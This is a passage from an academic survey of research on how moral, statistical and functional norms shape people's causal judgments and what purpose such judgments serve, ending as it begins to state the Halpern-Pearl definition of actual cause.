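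The models' predictions were wrong in a different way for students' judgments about what would have happened. Some mice had C but not B, and students judged how likely D would have been if C had been absent too. In the models, B had a fair chance of being present in the imagined case and could then have produced D. The students gave lower probabilities, apparently because they assumed that B would still have been absent. If so, people hold some parts of the actual world fixed more firmly than others, whereas a model with a single value of *s* treats them all the same. People may keep a variable fixed when it seems unconnected to the change they are imagining.

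## Are people judging causation, or expressing blame?

The measures of causal strength rest on the assumption that people who call Professor Smith the cause of the pen shortage are judging causation. But people also say "he caused it" to blame someone. If the participants in these experiments were mainly blaming Professor Smith, we can learn little from their answers about how people think about causes, and a model of causation may not need norms at all.

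In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) describe a story in which Mark is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren. A cat jumps out of a bush, Lauren steps aside into Mark's path, and they collide. Most people say the cat caused the accident. When rollerblading on the footpath is against the rules, most people say Mark caused it. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed four main explanations for changes like this.

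### Four explanations

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks people should work out what someone did and knew before deciding whether to blame them, but often start with a desire to blame and then exaggerate the person's causal role to justify it. On this bias view, the ordinary concept of a cause has nothing to do with norms, and people just apply it badly. Anything that makes the person look bad should therefore raise their causal rating, even if it has no bearing on the outcome.

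Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose deny that people are making a mistake. On their responsibility view, "Mark caused the accident" means something close to "Mark is responsible for the accident", so people are right to consider the rule. But they should consider only things that bear on his responsibility, such as what he knew or how carefully he was skating, and not his race, gender or general character.

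Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that a question like "Did Mark cause the accident?" is ambiguous. It can be about what produced the collision or who is accountable for it, and people are more likely to read it the second way when someone has broken a rule. On this pragmatic view, norms affect how people understand the word "cause" in a conversation but not how they reason about causes. If this is right, the effect of norms should disappear when the task makes clear that the question is about the mechanism, and it shouldn't occur with objects, since nobody holds objects accountable.

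The fourth explanation underlies most of the formal measures. Hitchcock and Knobe, and later Kominsky and Phillips, hold that norms change which alternatives seem relevant. *Cause and Norm* gives the example of a journal that rejects a paper because the reviewer can't stand the word "and". The paper's authors will consider what would have happened with an ordinary reviewer, but not what would have happened if this one had written a catchy pop song about their paper. On this relevance view, people judge an abnormal event to be a cause when the outcome would have been different if something more normal had happened. The effect should therefore occur with devices and good outcomes too, but not when following the rule would have made no difference.

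### A driver with something to hide

In 1992 Alicke published an experiment about a man who speeds home and collides with another car. In one version he is hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other he wants to hide a vial of cocaine from them. People rated him as more of a cause of the accident when he wanted to hide the cocaine. He was speeding in both versions, so the result suggested that people's opinion of the driver's character distorted their judgment of what caused the crash.

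Güver and Kneer report that Sytsma repeated the study several times and found that people also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver. How well someone drives affects his responsibility for a crash, so the responsibility view can explain the result after all. Sytsma allows that a feature with no direct bearing on responsibility may affect causal ratings if it gives people reason to infer something that does bear on responsibility. He also found that breaking a norm had only a marginal direct effect once the stories made clear what the person knew and wanted.

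Sytsma's reply answers this experiment well, but it makes the responsibility view hard to test, because almost any bad trait might suggest carelessness, poor skill or bad intentions. A better test would use a fault from which people can't infer any of these.

### When there is nobody to blame

Another way to separate the explanations is to test a case where someone breaks a norm but nobody is to blame for the outcome. Hitchcock and Knobe point out that the blame explanations depend on the judgment that Professor Smith is to blame for the shortage, while their own needs only the judgment that he shouldn't have taken the pen. Their explanation fits the results from their story about the forbidden drug, where people rated the doctor as more of a cause of the recovery, although nobody can be to blame for a recovery.

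Alicke could reply that some participants may have admired the doctor for taking a risk that paid off, since he thinks a desire to praise can distort causal judgments too. Kirfel and Phillips also cite two studies in which breaking a norm had a smaller effect when the outcome was good, which is some evidence that blame affects causal judgments. The case of the two wires is harder for Alicke to explain, because people don't praise or blame a wire for touching a battery.

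Samland and Waldmann (2016) produced evidence on the other side with a story about a garden. Tom has two gardeners, Alex and Benni, who each look after a third of the plants alone and share the rest. Tom reads that mixing fertilizers can damage plants, so he wants both men to use fertilizer A. Alex does, but Benni uses fertilizer B, and the plants they share dry up. The broken rule affected people's answers about the gardeners but not about the chemicals. Samland and Waldmann argued that this counts against the relevance view. If people imagine Benni following the rule, they must imagine him not using fertilizer B, so fertilizer B should also seem more of a cause.

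Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, replied that the alternatives people imagine may be narrower than this. People might think about Benni acting differently without thinking about the chemical doing anything different. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment and also asked which alternatives were relevant. Among the 439 people in the analysis, judgments of relevance and causation followed much the same pattern. The two judgments correlated at 0.65 for the gardeners but only 0.28 for the chemicals.

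In their second experiment, Phillips and Kominsky had an object violate a norm of its own. A vending machine in a university department dispenses pencils and erasers. Professor Smith pulls the red lever and an assistant pulls the black one, and later a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version, both people are allowed to take pencils and both levers work. In another, faculty members aren't allowed to take pencils, and Professor Smith knows this. In the third, the red lever is supposed to drop only an eraser, which is what Professor Smith wants, but it always drops a broken pencil too.

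In the answers analyzed, from 258 people, participants favored Professor Smith over the assistant as the cause when he broke the rule, but they didn't favor his lever over the assistant's. When the lever malfunctioned, they favored the red lever over the black one but didn't favor Professor Smith over the assistant. Judgments about which alternatives were relevant changed in the same way. People knew that the malfunction was very likely, so the lever can't have stood out merely because it did something unusual. Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, again found that a malfunction affects causal judgments about a device much as wrongdoing affects judgments about a person.

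These results are a problem for the pragmatic view, because people don't hold a lever accountable. A defender could reply that people do call faulty brakes "responsible" for a crash, but "responsible" there seems to mean little more than "the cause", so the explanation is no longer about blame. A better objection is that the faulty lever wasted a pencil nobody had asked for, so breaking a norm wasn't the only difference between the two levers.

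### People who don't know the rule

Blame usually depends on what someone knew, so if causal ratings fall when a rule-breaker didn't know the rule, that looks like evidence that people are assigning responsibility. In the bear and hedgehog study, *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge* (2016) by Samland and colleagues, adults stopped singling out the hedgehog when it didn't know the rule about pens. Judgments in the garden story also depend on whether Benni chose the wrong fertilizer, mistook it for the right one, never heard about the rule, or believed a lie that Alex told to get him into trouble.

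This seems to be a problem for the relevance view, since Benni departs from Tom's wishes in every version. But people also find it less relevant that an ignorant person might have acted differently, and Kominsky and Phillips found that these relevance judgments predicted the differences in causal ratings. They suggest that how normal an action seems depends partly on what could be expected of someone with the same knowledge. Sytsma replies that moral evaluation may come first and determine which alternatives people think about. The garden experiment can't rule this out, because although participants answered the question about relevance before the one about causes, they may already have formed an opinion of Benni.

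Kirfel and Phillips looked for the same effect of ignorance in other judgments. When they repeated the twelve earlier studies, they added versions in which the person doesn't know he is breaking a norm. In one, the ship's captain throws cargo overboard without knowing that people are hiding in it. Across these judgments, the effect of breaking a norm depended largely on whether the person knew he was breaking it. Participants were also less likely to consider what an ignorant person could have done instead.

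Ignorance affects more than judgments of causation, and this breadth matters more than the effect by itself. An ambiguity in the word "cause" would not explain why the same pattern appears when people judge whether a captain had to throw his cargo overboard. A more general explanation fits better, but the relevance view and the bias view are both general enough. This experiment can't easily distinguish between them, because ignorance makes an alternative seem less relevant and also makes a person less blameworthy.

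### Learning from cases

In nearly all of these studies, people judge what caused an outcome from a verbal description. In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery investigated whether norms still matter when people learn about a cause by observing it. In their first experiment, 63 students read about Smith, a cancer researcher whose greenhouse holds the last known orchids of a species that might provide a cure. His neighbor Jones hates him and wants to kill the plants. Jones steals a bottle labeled "poison" from a farmer's shed and injects the liquid into one of the greenhouse hoses. The farmer reuses bottles, so the liquid may be poison, fertilizer or plain water, but Jones doesn't know this.

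The students then saw 48 plants one at a time, learning whether each had received the liquid and whether it was dead or alive. Afterwards, they rated the liquid's effect on a scale from −100 to 100. They did the same for a morally neutral story about a doctor trying to find out whether contact with a certain plant causes a rash. In one pattern of cases, the effect occurred in 75% of cases with the possible cause and 25% of cases without it, and in another it was equally common in both.

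The ratings followed the pattern in the cases, and whether the story involved wrongdoing made no detectable difference. A second experiment, with 48 people, gave the same result. Together, the two experiments were large enough to make a moderate effect of the moral story unlikely, but not to rule out a small one. Danks and colleagues then gave other people the same stories without the series of cases, telling them only whether most, about half or few of the plants had died or people had rashes. This time the causal ratings were higher for the story about Jones.

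In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, Samland and Waldmann (2015) also found that norms stopped affecting causal judgments when people learned from a series of cases. They think this supports the pragmatic view, since a task about frequencies makes clear that the question is about the mechanism.

The results refute the claim that moral considerations affect every kind of causal thinking, but it isn't clear that they conflict with the relevance view. The students were judging how strongly a liquid tends to kill plants, which is part of the causal structure. *Cause and Norm* accepts that norms play no role there, and its claim is only about actual causation. The contrast with the purely verbal version is also harder to interpret than it looks, because someone who reads only that a few plants died still knows that the bottle was labelled "poison", which is a good reason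 to suspect the liquid, whatever one thinks of Jones.

### Caused, killed and took

English speakers describe causation with many verbs besides "cause", such as "push", "break" and "burn". If norms affect how people think about causes in general, they might also affect these descriptions. In *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers wrote stories that left the crucial act unstated, so participants had to infer it.

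In their version of the pen story, Professor Smith and an assistant each go to the receptionist's office to look for a pen, and either the professor or the assistant isn't allowed to use the pens there. In the second story, Mrs. Smith is late for an appointment and can't find her keys. The keys are in a drawer, which is either where her husband said he would leave them or where she had told him not to put things. In the third, Alex and Benni are experimenting on a mouse. One is supposed to inject a dose of poison too small to kill it, and the other is supposed to inject an antidote. The one responsible for the antidote secretly injects more poison instead, and the mouse dies. Participants judged Alex, who broke the rules in only one of the two versions.

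| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Broke a rule | Broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith caused the problem | 5.32 | 3.70 |
| Professor Smith took a pen | 5.82 | 5.97 |
| Mr. Smith caused his wife to be late | 6.14 | 2.64 |
| Mr. Smith made his wife late | 6.11 | 3.44 |
| Mr. Smith put the keys in the drawer | 6.81 | 6.68 |
| Alex caused the mouse to die | 5.83 | 3.58 |
| Alex killed the mouse | 5.80 | 3.65 |
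| Alex injected the mouse with the poison | 5.56 | 6.00 |

Breaking a rule had a large effect on "caused", "made" and "killed", but no significant effect on "took", "put" or "injected". Schwenkler and Sievers conclude that the first three verbs express responsibility for something bad, while the others merely describe what happened. They also cite a study by Sytsma and others of large collections of English texts, which suggests that people most often use "cause" to assign responsibility for bad outcomes, unlike verbs such as "create" or "produce".

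But the relevance view can also explain these ratings. The mouse's death depended on both injections, but Alex injected the poison by herself, and nothing Benni did competes with her as the cause of that. Schwenkler and Sievers designed a fourth experiment to address this problem. In their animation, a circle and a square take turns jumping onto a platform, with a signal showing whose turn it is. Each jump throws a triangle into the air. Finally both jump at once, and the triangle flies higher than usual, falls and shatters. In one version, the square makes this last jump out of turn.

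When the square violated the rule, 39% of participants said it alone caused the triangle to break, compared with 1% when both shapes had permission to jump. For "broke", the figures were 32% and 1%. For "bounced the triangle into the air", they were 15% and 8%, not a significant difference. Schwenkler and Sievers argue that the bounce depended on both shapes just as the breaking did, so the relevance view should predict an effect there too.

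But participants had already watched each shape bounce the triangle by itself. Either jump was enough to bounce it, whereas the breaking seems to have required both. The relevance view predicts that violating a rule makes something more of a cause only when it was necessary for the outcome, so it doesn't predict an increase for "bounced". These experiments show that norms don't affect many ordinary causal descriptions, but they don't establish that the descriptions norms do affect are really about blame.

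### A dress code, a green cap and a gray trash bag

Güver and Kneer tested this more directly by using rules that had nothing to do with the harm. Breaking these rules shouldn't affect whether the harm happened or anyone's responsibility for it. They analyzed answers from 2,688 people in the United States across five preregistered experiments.

In the first story, which they based on a real case, Mark is smoking at a music festival. Lauren, who is in charge of the special effects, fires colored powder over the crowd. Neither she nor the crowd knows that the powder can burn. It touches Mark's cigarette and ignites, injuring several people. The story had four versions:

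- It says nothing about whether smoking is allowed.
- The festival forbids smoking, a rule that is relevant to the accident.
- The festival has a dress code against going topless, and Mark comes in only his underwear. The rule is reasonable but irrelevant to the accident.
- The organizers ask everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record. Mark agrees but then decides against it, and the attempt fails. Güver and Kneer call this a silly rule.

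In the first experiment, each of 195 people read one version and rated how much Mark had caused the injuries. In the second, 287 people each read the version without a rule next to one of the other three, with the man in the second story renamed John, and rated both men. The third experiment repeated both procedures with a new story. Mark leaves his trash outside his apartment building, sparks from a construction worker's saw set it on fire, and the fire spreads and injures several tenants. The relevant rule forbids leaving things near entrances. The irrelevant rule requires blue trash bags, but Mark uses gray ones that are otherwise identical. The silly rule requires tenants to tie their bags with a sailor's knot.

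The table gives the size of the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference in ratings relative to how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of breaking the rule on causal ratings (*d*) | Relevant rule | Irrelevant rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival, each person read one story | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Festival, two stories side by side | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
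| Trash bags, each person read one story | 1.85 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Trash bags, two stories side by side | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

People who read a single story thought Mark was more of a cause of the injuries, and more to blame, if he had broken a dress code. When people could compare the two men, the dress code and the green cap no longer made a significant difference. More than 70% gave both men the same causal rating in the dress code case, and more than 80% did in the cap case. The color of the trash bag still had some effect when people could compare the men, but 74% gave them identical ratings.

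The relevant rules still affected causal ratings. Only about a third of participants gave the same rating to the smoker who broke the rule and the one who didn't, and 42% gave equal ratings in the trash bag story. It is hard to say exactly how much the comparison reduced the effect of these rules, because the side-by-side figures are scaled by how much the difference between the two ratings varied from person to person. But this doesn't affect the main contrast between relevant rules and the others.

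A defender of the responsibility view could reply, as Sytsma did about the cocaine, that people inferred something relevant from the broken rule. In the first three experiments, however, people gave very low ratings to the claims that Mark knew the injuries would happen or wanted them to, and breaking an irrelevant or silly rule didn't significantly raise those ratings. So Güver and Kneer considered whether breaking such a rule made the accident seem more foreseeable. If it did, people might reasonably think Mark had been negligent.

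In the fourth experiment, 960 people read the trash bag story. Some rated how foreseeable the injuries were after learning about the fire, and they gave higher ratings when Mark had used the wrong bag (*d* = 0.34) or the wrong knot (0.28). Others rated foreseeability before learning about the fire, and breaking these rules made almost no difference to their ratings (0.03 and 0.06). After reading the rest of the story, this second group still rated Mark as more of a cause if he had broken either rule (0.71 and 0.77). The difference in the first group's foreseeability ratings therefore seems to come from hindsight bias, in which an event looks more predictable once people know it happened.

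The fifth experiment found the same pattern with 680 people and a story about a shooting range. A wild boar frightens a hiker, who tumbles down a hill into the path of Mark's bullet. People rated Mark as more of a cause if he had sneaked in potato chips and a soft drink against the rules, though this didn't make the accident seem more foreseeable. Using the range while it was closed did make the accident seem more foreseeable, but that increase (0.50) was too small to explain the whole rise in his causal rating (1.67).

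### How each explanation can respond

These results count most against the responsibility view. Its defenders could reply in two ways, but both replies are weakened by the fact that most people gave the two men the same rating when they saw them side by side. The first reply is that someone who ignores a dress code seems generally careless, which Güver and Kneer didn't measure. But people could have drawn the same conclusion when they compared the two men. The second is to adopt a looser view, on which anything that makes people hold Mark responsible may properly affect whether they call him a cause. But the equal ratings suggest that people themselves don't think a green cap should matter.

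The relevance view also has trouble with this case, because Mark's cigarette would still have ignited the powder if he had worn a shirt. Güver and Kneer acknowledge that they didn't ask participants whether following the rule would have made the accident less likely, though they expect people would say no. A defender of the view might suggest that breaking any rule draws attention to Mark as a whole, so that people start to imagine him staying at home or not smoking. This is possible, and researchers could test it by asking participants how relevant those alternatives are. But it goes beyond Hitchcock and Knobe's proposal that people imagine the abnormal event itself replaced by a more normal one.

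The pragmatic view allows for the effect of silly rules, since breaking any rule might lead people to read the question as one about accountability. Güver and Kneer object that the view can't easily explain why the relevant rules still mattered when people rated the two men side by side, because people would have to read the same question differently for each man, even though the two rating scales were one below the other. This objection isn't very strong, because people could have read the question as one about accountability for both men and decided that the one who smoked against the rules was more accountable.

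The bias view best explains the effect of the irrelevant rules. In the combined data from the two groups who read single stories, the effect of each kind of rule on causal ratings was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for blame ratings. The bias view predicts this, but the result doesn't establish that blame came first. People rated causation and blame together, so judging that Mark was the cause may just as well have led them to blame him.

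The bias view explains less well why relevant rules keep their effect. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases are hard to shake even when people can see them. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people's choices between risky policies changed depending on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost, and each wording continued to sway people after they had noticed the inconsistency. The effect of relevant rules could persist in the same way. But if an effect counts as a bias whether or not it disappears on reflection, no result of this kind could be evidence against the view.

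### Which part is a mistake?

The effect of irrelevant rules looks like an error by the participants' own standards, not just a philosopher's, since most of them stopped showing it when they could compare the cases. Seeing the stories side by side may simply have prompted people to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they always read the version without a rule first and the only important difference between the stories was easy to spot. But people who wanted to appear consistent could also have ignored the smoking ban, and most didn't.

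A weakness of the festival stories is that Mark breaks a promise about the green cap and spoils a world record, so people may have had a better reason to dislike him than the word "silly" suggests. This is less of a problem for the gray trash bag and the potato chips, which had similar effects.

Errors of this kind could matter in court. In Britain and the United States, juries often decide what caused a harm, and judges have told them to use the ordinary meaning of "cause". Courts treat breaking a rule as irrelevant if it had no connection with the harm, but a juror hears about one defendant and can't compare him with someone who acted the same way without breaking the rule. Güver and Kneer worry that jurors may exaggerate the causal role of people whose behavior was objectionable in some unrelated way.

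For most people, the effect of relevant rules survives reflection, and the fact that irrelevant rules can also have an effect is no reason to dismiss it. Blame can't be the whole explanation, because people also favor the misplaced wire, the faulty lever and the unlikely draw from an urn as causes. The relevance view explains these cases more naturally than its rivals do. But blame probably adds something when the abnormal event is a person's wrongdoing. In the experiments by Icard and colleagues, a broken rule raised causal ratings more than improbability did. The extra increase could come from blame, the meaning of "cause", or a moral rule making an alternative seem especially relevant.

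This means that formal models of causal judgment can't safely be built to fit the raw ratings. A model that rated Mark as more of a cause of the explosion because he had refused to wear a green cap would match what people said after reading one story, but most of them would reject that rating after reading two.

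## What is the use of causal judgments that depend on norms?

If even an irrelevant rule can influence causal judgments, perhaps people would do better to keep norms out of them. A structural causal model without norms lets us predict what will happen, work out the effect of any intervention and answer counterfactual questions. If we know that the pen shortage depended equally on the professor and the assistant, calling the professor the cause seems to tell us nothing more about how it happened, so this judgment needs some other purpose.

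### Choosing what to change

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe describe a student who fails a test and wonders how she could have avoided it. She wouldn't have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All three claims may be true, but only the last suggests something she could sensibly do differently. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that causal structure shows everything one could change to affect an outcome, and that judgments about the cause pick out which of these things one should change.

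They argue that a concept of cause that depends on norms is worth having because it usually leads people to good targets for intervention. They don't define a cause as the best thing to change, or claim that people have this purpose in mind, since their relevance view already describes how people judge causes. They compare this with the value of causal knowledge in general. The wish to control things helps explain why people care about causes, but the definition of a cause can't require human control, because astrophysics studies causes that nobody could ever manipulate.

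Hitchcock and Knobe give a separate argument for each kind of norm. For statistical norms, they return to the reviewer who rejects papers for using the word "and". A rejected author could have avoided rejection by getting another reviewer or by hardly using the word, but only the first strategy would help with future papers. The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. A hospital that wanted more patients to receive the forbidden kidney drug should encourage the doctors to sign, because the pharmacists already do.

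For moral norms, they argue that it is better to stop the professor from doing something wrong than to inconvenience the assistant, even if both would work equally well. For norms of proper functioning, they use the factory where Lauren is supposed to oil the machines. Getting Jane to do it instead might take her away from her own work, and if everyone does their assigned job, nobody has to coordinate or understand the whole factory.

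### Which intervention works best?

These arguments all favor changing the abnormal event, so they don't explain why people prefer the normal cause when either event is enough. Later versions of the proposal do, because the best intervention also depends on how the causes combine. Woodward (2025), in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, gives the example of two fatal diseases, one common and one rare, where preventing the common one would save more lives. But if a fire needs both dry leaves and a lit match, and the leaves are usually present, someone who wants a fire should supply the match.

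The game with green and blue balls works the same way. If a player needs both colors, guaranteeing the rare green ball raises his chance of winning from 9% to 90%, while guaranteeing the common blue ball raises it only to 10%. If either color is enough, guaranteeing either ball makes him certain to win. To explain why people then prefer the blue ball, we have to suppose they are thinking about how to stop him winning, since removing the blue ball would reduce his chance from 91% to 10%. It isn't obvious why people would switch goals.

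Woodward replies that naming the usual favorite does no harm under the other goal, since both interventions are then equally good. This is true only if the intervention is certain to work. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) invented a game show that includes less reliable interventions. It has two switches, one that turns on 20% of the time and one that turns on 80% of the time. The table gives the chance of a good result from intervening on the unlikely switch, then on the likely one.

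| Available intervention | Both needed, to win a point | Both needed, to avoid losing a point | Either enough, to win a point | Either enough, to avoid losing a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a switch on or off | 80% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 20% / 80% |
| Shift its probability by 20 points | 32% / 20% | 100% / 88% | 88% / 100% | 20% / 32% |
| Move its probability to 90% (to win) or 10% (to avoid losing) | 72% / 18% | 92% / 98% | 98% / 92% | 18% / 72% |

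In the bottom row, the likely switch is the better target for avoiding a loss, even though both switches are necessary for the loss. An explanation meant to guide action should therefore sometimes name the normal cause in a conjunctive structure.

In the experiment, 590 people played with a teammate who didn't know how likely each switch was to turn on. Both switches turned on in the first round. Before choosing a switch to intervene on in the next round, the teammate asked why they had won or lost a point. Participants could name either switch or say that both explanations were equally good. They had no general preference for the normal or the abnormal cause. They tended to name the switch that was better to intervene on, but they said "equally good" more often than they did when choosing an intervention for themselves.

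The researchers' model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its usefulness (weight 0.84) and its accuracy (weight 0.16). Usefulness is the teammate's chance of success if she follows the explanation. Only "equally good" counts as accurate, because both switches were causes. For the top left case in the table, the model predicts that 53% of people will name the unlikely switch, 9% the likely one and 38% neither. Across all conditions, its predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's explanations, compared with 0.61 for usefulness alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone.

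This is good evidence that people adapt their explanations to what a listener can do, but weaker evidence about the pen vignette, where no listener is about to act. Also, in the model, people select causes according to what is useful to say, and an egalitarian about causes could accept that.

In 2018, Morris and others proposed a use for causal judgments that doesn't require a listener. As Kirfel and colleagues describe it, people who repeatedly judge whether an event caused an outcome are gradually estimating how well intervening on that event would work. *Looking back to plan ahead* develops the idea into a formal account of planning. For example, someone might judge that a viral advertising campaign did more than a celebrity endorsement to sell a product, and use many such judgments to decide how to sell other products. The account explains why people favor a rare event as the cause when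 the other events the outcome required are common, and why their judgments depend on what was necessary in the actual circumstances. But even if causal ratings closely match the effectiveness of interventions, people may not use them for planning. An experiment would have to test whether making these judgments improves people's later decisions.

### Dependence that carries over

The psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Susan Carey, and Hitchcock in later work, suggest a different purpose. They think causal judgments identify relationships that continue to hold when background conditions change, which makes them useful for prediction and control. Philosophers call such relationships invariant. For example, going without food kills people in almost any circumstances. By contrast, a person can't write a paragraph if a meteor hits them, but not being hit rarely leads them to write one.

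Blanchard's *Invariance and Causation by Absence* points out that the two answers make different predictions. If causal judgments identify targets for intervention, normality should matter a great deal, because abnormal factors are generally easier and more appropriate to change. If they identify portable relationships, invariance should matter more. But the predictions overlap. When a cause produces its effect whatever else happens, changing other things won't prevent the effect, so the invariant cause is also the best target for intervention.

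In a reply to Blanchard, Woodward proposes testing cases where starvation is common, as it was in the Soviet Union in the 1930s. He suspects that people would still say lack of food caused a death, which would suggest that invariance matters independently of normality. But people might still see starvation as abnormal, because it departs from healthy functioning however common it is.

The two answers differ more clearly when someone breaks a rule. Forbidding professors to take pens doesn't change whether pens run out when two people take them, and the professors in the vignette take pens as often as the assistants do. So portability gives no reason to single out Professor Smith, but the intervention answer does.

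Woodward describes another case, in which malnutrition kills only in combination with an infection, which could be any of many. A doctor would probably write the infection on the death certificate. The infection also scores higher on the necessity-sufficiency measure, since any particular infection is rarer than malnutrition. But malnutrition is the more portable cause. It is also the better target, because preventing one infection leaves the patient exposed to the others. Woodward knows of no experiments on such cases, but thinks there is a good argument for naming malnutrition even if most people don't. The argument is reasonable as advice, but if people usually named the infection, that would count against the idea that their judgments reliably serve either purpose.

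### What a listener can infer

A listener can also learn things from an explanation that the speaker doesn't mention. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) gives the example of Suzy, who has to pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate knows that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but has forgotten which. Suzy says that she got in because she passed anatomy. Her flatmate can infer that anatomy was the subject she was likely to fail, since people usually name the abnormal cause when both causes are necessary.

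In their first experiment, 154 people saw either two balls trying to pass through blockers or two employees setting off a motion detector. When the outcome needed both events, 89% of participants chose the abnormal one as the explanation, compared with 32% when either was enough. Participants then learned which event someone else had given as the explanation in a similar case, and judged whether that event was normal or abnormal. On a scale where 100 means certainly abnormal and 50 means unsure, the average was 85 when both events were necessary and 41, much closer to unsure, when either was enough. The results did not detectably differ between abnormal events that were improbable and those that went against instructions.

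A second experiment found that people can also infer how causes combine if they know which one is abnormal. Suppose the flatmate knows that anatomy was the harder test for Suzy, but not whether she needed to pass both tests or only one. He thinks these are equally likely, and assumes that Suzy chooses explanations as the participants did. When she names anatomy, Bayes' rule gives

P(both needed | she names anatomy) = (0.89 × 0.5) / (0.89 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74.

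If she named physiology instead, the probability would be 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.68), or about 0.14. The inference is this strong partly because Suzy, like the participants, has to name one test. In everyday conversation she could say that she passed both.

This explains how listeners benefit from the pattern but not why speakers follow it. Listeners could learn just as much from the opposite pattern, in which everyone named the normal cause when both were necessary and the abnormal one when either was enough. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, provide the missing reason by combining communication with intervention. In their example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the roof and the drought but not how fires start, and he asks Alice why the house burned.

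Alice doesn't know what Bob will do with her answer, so she tries to give him information useful for many purposes. The researchers represent this as a game in which Bob chooses one factor, new circumstances are drawn at random, and he wins if changing that factor would change whether the house burns. Suppose 10% of houses are thatched and there is a drought 70% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof matters only in a drought, so Bob wins 70% of the time by choosing the roof and 10% by choosing the drought. If either alone is enough, he wins 30% of the time with the roof and 90% with the drought. Alice should therefore name the roof in the first case and the drought in the second, and Bob can infer from her answer how the causes combine.

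The same game correctly predicts that people favor the 50% urn in Quillien and Lucas's three-urn case, where the player needed two colored balls. Changing the draw from that urn would change the result in about 90% of rounds, compared with 50% for each of the other two. But the game doesn't depend on what actually happened, so it can't explain why people preferred the 5% urn after the player drew a black ball from the 95% urn. Harding and colleagues note that this score becomes Quillien and Lucas's measure if the new circumstances are sampled as Lucas and Kemp propose, so that they stay close to the actual ones.

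*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues more generally that many familiar features of good explanations emerge from conversation, as long as "because" communicates that one thing depends on another. But speakers often have to work out what happened before they can explain it. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people had to do both. They inferred unobserved causes from the evidence and showed the usual signs of causal selection. Their preferences among explanations, however, differed from the predictions in important ways.

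### Choices that remain unexplained

Woodward also discusses the psychologist Patricia Cheng's idea that people treat selection as diagnosis. If two diseases could each produce a patient's symptoms and we don't know which one she has, we should guess the more common one. When a fire needs both leaves and a match, people may instead ask what would explain there being no fire. A missing match is the more likely explanation, so they select the match. This idea predicts the pattern in people's judgments, but people in the experiments already know that both causes occurred, so they have nothing to diagnose.

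One experiment is hard for several of these accounts to explain. In animations by Gerstenberg and Icard, a ball goes through a gate only if two other balls get past their blockers. When both are blocked, either block would have been enough to keep the ball out, so people should select the more usual one as the cause, as they do in other disjunctive cases. Instead, they chose each about half the time. Woodward suggests that they may have been thinking about how to bring about the same result, which either block would achieve. But that goal would also make people indifferent in ordinary disjunctive cases, where they prefer the normal cause.

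Woodward concludes that selection judgments often have a sensible basis. He thinks the intervention answer is arguably more general than the necessity-sufficiency measure, and that the diagnosis answer deserves more study. He also thinks selection is only one kind of causal judgment. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's arrives, her throw is the cause, no matter how often each of them throws rocks. Norms can therefore influence selection without threatening the objectivity of causal claims in general.

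### Unjust rules and lightning

Suppose a department allows men but not women to take pens, and a man and a woman take the last two. Hitchcock and Knobe's moral argument gives no reason to call the woman the cause, because it applies only if the rule is reasonable enough that breaking it is wrong. Someone who accepts the rule may still call her the cause, and will then try to change the wrong thing.

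Their argument about proper functioning is harder to apply. They imagine a doll company with rich, corrupt owners and prices most families can't afford. Breaking its production rules may not be morally wrong, but they compare these rules to the design of a machine because following them keeps the factory running efficiently. But this is a good reason to target the rule-breaker only if one wants the factory to run.

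Portable dependence avoids the problem by leaving out the rule, so it can't explain why anyone would select the woman as the cause. The communicative answer can explain this without assuming that the rule is good. A listener who hears that she caused the shortage may correctly infer that the department didn't allow her to take pens. But if he could abolish the rule, hearing either person named as the cause would be a poor guide to what he should do.

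Lightning raises a different problem because, as Woodward points out, it is rare but hard to intervene on, unlike a lit match. If people selected the most practical target, they would often blame a forest fire on the dry leaves, which someone could have cleared away. Hitchcock and Knobe can reply that their criteria only tend to pick out good targets, and they admit that the criteria won't always find the best one. This is fair, but it makes their proposal difficult to refute with single cases. As a better test, Woodward suggests varying how hard a cause is to change while keeping its rarity fixed.

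The other two answers explain the lightning example better. Lightning would start a fire in any forest with dry leaves, so the relationship between lightning and fire carries over to the many places where dry leaves are common. A listener who hears that lightning caused the fire can also infer that the dry leaves were normal, which is useful if he can clear leaves but can't stop lightning.

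## How can a structural causal model be given a normality ordering?

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the equations of a structural causal model and add a ranking of possible situations from more to less normal. This is simpler than giving each event a probability, as measures of causal strength do. The ranking determines which situations can be used to show that an outcome depended on an event, so it must be combined with a definition of cause. Halpern and Hitchcock use the Halpern-Pearl definition, but they think the method would work with many others.

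### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The but-for test fails when a backup assassin stands ready to poison the drink, because the victim would have died anyway. The Halpern-Pearl definition handles such cases by asking whether the outcome would have depended on the event under suitable changes to other variables. Let [X ← x] φ mean that φ would hold if an intervention set X to x. In a given context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

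1. X = x and φ both actually hold.
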